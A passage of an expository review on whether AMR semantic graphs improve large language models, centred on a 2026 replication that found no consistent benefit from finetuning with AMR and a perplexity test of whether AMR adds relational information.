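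They also tested a milder version of the proposal without finetuning. Rules turned each link of a graph into a short sentence, and GPT-4o mini made the sentences more fluent. With these descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B improved on all ten tasks, for instance from 41.6 to 44.8 on paraphrases, while GPT-4o mini improved on only four. Stronger models seemed to benefit less.

### The 2026 replication

The best evidence that modern models can benefit from AMR was the finetuning result, which didn't hold up when Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*. They covered nine of the original ten tasks because Zhang and colleagues had not published the prompts used to generate the artificial data for the tenth. They also had to reconstruct some settings because they had no access to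 the original code.

The researchers chose the learning rate separately for each condition, using held-out data, so that neither text nor AMR had settings tuned for the other. A leading parser supplied the AMRs. They trained each model with five random seeds, once on all tasks together and once on each task separately. The table compares the original study with the replication for Llama trained on all tasks together. The original study's scores with structure are averages over the three formats.

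| Task | Original, text | Original, with structure | Replication, text | Replication, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Film reviews | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| SNLI | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Biomedical events | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| News topics | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
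| Named entities | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

The replication's text-only model beat the original model with structure on seven of the nine tasks, all except translation and biomedical events. The original text-only model scored close to guessing on SNLI, while BERT reaches about 91%, so the original model had hardly learned the task. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the reported gains to a faulty experimental setup, but they can't identify the fault without the code. AMR may have partly compensated for this fault, which the working baseline did not have.

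Averaged over the nine tasks, adding AMR changed the replication's scores by between −0.4 and +0.1 points, depending on the model and whether it learned the tasks jointly or separately. Nguyen and colleagues ran 36 significance tests, one for each combination of task, model and type of training. Two differences were significant at the 5% level, about as many as one would expect by chance. Qwen did better with text alone on SNLI after separate training, and Llama did better with AMR on database queries after joint training.

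The published averages and standard deviations don't fully match these tests. In a standard t-test on those figures, with five runs per condition, neither of the two differences is significant, but at least two others are. Both are for Qwen after joint training, where AMR helped on database queries (61.9 against 59.2) and hurt on news topics (91.2 against 92.3). The discrepancy deserves an explanation, but neither set of tests shows a consistent benefit.

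Several of the nine tasks leave little room for improvement, so the researchers added four harder ones with longer texts: finding the participants in an event, summarizing news articles, answering logic questions, and judging inferences written to fool earlier models. They placed each sentence's AMR directly after the sentence. Scores with AMR were mostly about the same as with text alone or slightly lower. The two largest differences were on the logic questions, where Llama gained 1.5 points after separate training and Qwen lost 1.9 after joint training. Text-only accuracy on those questions was 55 to 71%, so high starting scores can't explain why AMR didn't help.

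The researchers also tried to make AMR easier to use. They first trained both models to turn AMRs back into sentences, which the models did almost as well as the best specialized system (a BLEU score of about 46 against 47.4). Finetuning the models on the tasks with AMR after this training still brought no consistent gain. In another version, a graph network converted the AMR into vectors for Llama, so the bracket notation wasn't needed. Results were again mixed, though each condition was run only once.

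The least negative result comes from a single run with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. After joint training, AMR raised the average by 1.2 points. More than half of that gain came from biomedical events, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama's scores had varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. After separate training, AMR lowered the average by 0.2 points. Several more runs would be needed to tell whether AMR helps the larger model.

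### Testing whether AMR adds relations

To find out why AMR doesn't help, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it makes a sentence's relations easier for a model to predict. Like any parse, an AMR can't add information to the sentence, but it could make relations explicit that the model would otherwise miss. The test has four steps:

1. Take a sentence S from the paraphrase data and parse it into an AMR, A.
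2. Have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, describe the relations in A in plain sentences. For the dog and the child, the description R might be "A dog did the biting. A child was bitten."
3. Measure how well the model under test predicts R when it has received only S.
4. Measure the same thing when it has received both S and A.

If AMR supplies relations that the model had missed, R should become much more probable:

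P(R | S, A) ≫ P(R | S)

If the model already gets the relations from the text, the two probabilities should be about equal. The researchers compared them using perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts R better.

But AMR could lower perplexity for other reasons. It lists the main concepts, which the description is likely to mention, and formal notation may make the model assign higher probability to short factual sentences. So a third condition kept the AMR's nodes and removed its relations. In the example of the dog and the child, the model would receive the sentence and the list "bite-01, dog, child".

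| Model | Text | Text and AMR | Text and nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama, finetuned on text | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Llama, finetuned with AMR | 3.66 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Llama, trained to read AMR, then finetuned with it | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.24 |
| Qwen, original | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen, finetuned on text | 5.10 | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| Qwen, finetuned with AMR | 5.07 | 4.29 | 4.37 |
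| Qwen, trained to read AMR, then finetuned with it | 3.98 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

AMR lowered perplexity in every case, but the last column shows that this is weak evidence for supplying structure. For the original Llama, the full AMR saved about 0.28 bits per token and the list of nodes alone saved 0.25, so the relations account for about a tenth of the saving. For the original Qwen, the relations made prediction slightly worse.

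Nguyen and colleagues conclude that AMR gives these models no relational knowledge that they can't already get from the text. Their conclusion is more convincing because parser errors should have favoured AMR in this test. Claude wrote each description from the AMR, so a parser mistake would usually appear in both, and a model with the AMR could predict the mistaken relation better than a model with only the sentence. AMR still had almost no advantage over the nodes.

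Other features of the comparison may hide a real effect. The list keeps the nodes in AMR order, where the agent usually comes before the patient, so it still hints at who did what. Shuffling the list would have been a stricter control. Averaging over all tokens also shrinks any effect, since most words in a description depend little on the relations. In a 20-token description, Llama's remaining reduction of about 0.03 bits per token adds up to 0.6 bits, which could matter if it all came from the one word that names the agent. The full AMR did slightly better than the nodes in six of the eight rows, but chance could explain that.

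The sample is also small, because the researchers drew only 300 sentences and had Claude remove those too simple to give an informative description, which left 178. They tested only the two 8-billion-parameter models and one semantic format, so we can't tell from the study whether DM or another format would do better. They also did not add structure during pretraining, when it could affect how a model learns to represent sentences. Zhang and colleagues had tried a small version of this by training Llama on a gigabyte of structures before finetuning. The average effect of AMR then went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 1.2, but problems with their baseline make this hard to interpret.

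### Redundant relations or an unusable format

The AMR results have two main interpretations. Models may already extract the relations, so a graph only repeats them, or they may lack some of the relations but be unable to use them when supplied as a graph.

The second interpretation fits the early prompting studies, where models had no training in combining AMR with a task, but it fits the later experiments less well. Raut and colleagues found that Llama, after seeing a few examples, could rebuild sentences from AMR with 81% similarity to the originals, and Nguyen and colleagues trained models to do this nearly as well as a specialized system. Models that can turn a graph into the right sentence must be able to read most of its relations. A model that can read a graph won't necessarily use it to solve a problem, but the finetuned models had thousands of chances to learn to do so.

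The first reading has more direct support for models of this size. The perplexity test is evidence for it, and polar probes recovered relations such as who follows whom from the hidden states of the same Llama model. This reading also explains why stronger models gained less from Zhang and colleagues' plain-language descriptions. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, but the smaller gains in stronger models give little reason to expect that AMR would help them more.

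Scores on ordinary tasks can't fully settle whether models need semantic structure supplied. Some tasks barely depend on semantic relations, and on a logic question a model can understand every relation and still draw the wrong conclusion. In both cases, supplying a correct graph of the relations wouldn't improve the score, whether or not the model had already worked them out itself.

Incorrect graphs are more informative, since they shouldn't mislead a model that can't use AMR. Zhang and colleagues corrected 70 faulty AMRs from each dataset, then tested models on the same sentences with both versions. On paraphrases, the faulty AMRs lowered Llama's score by 7.7 points, and the corrected ones raised it by 0.3. For GPT-4o mini, the changes were −3.1 and +1.3. With only 70 sentences, a few answers can shift a score by a few points, and this study's finetuning results failed to replicate. But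 if the pattern is real, the models use relations from the graph, and a correct graph mostly repeats what they already get from the sentence.
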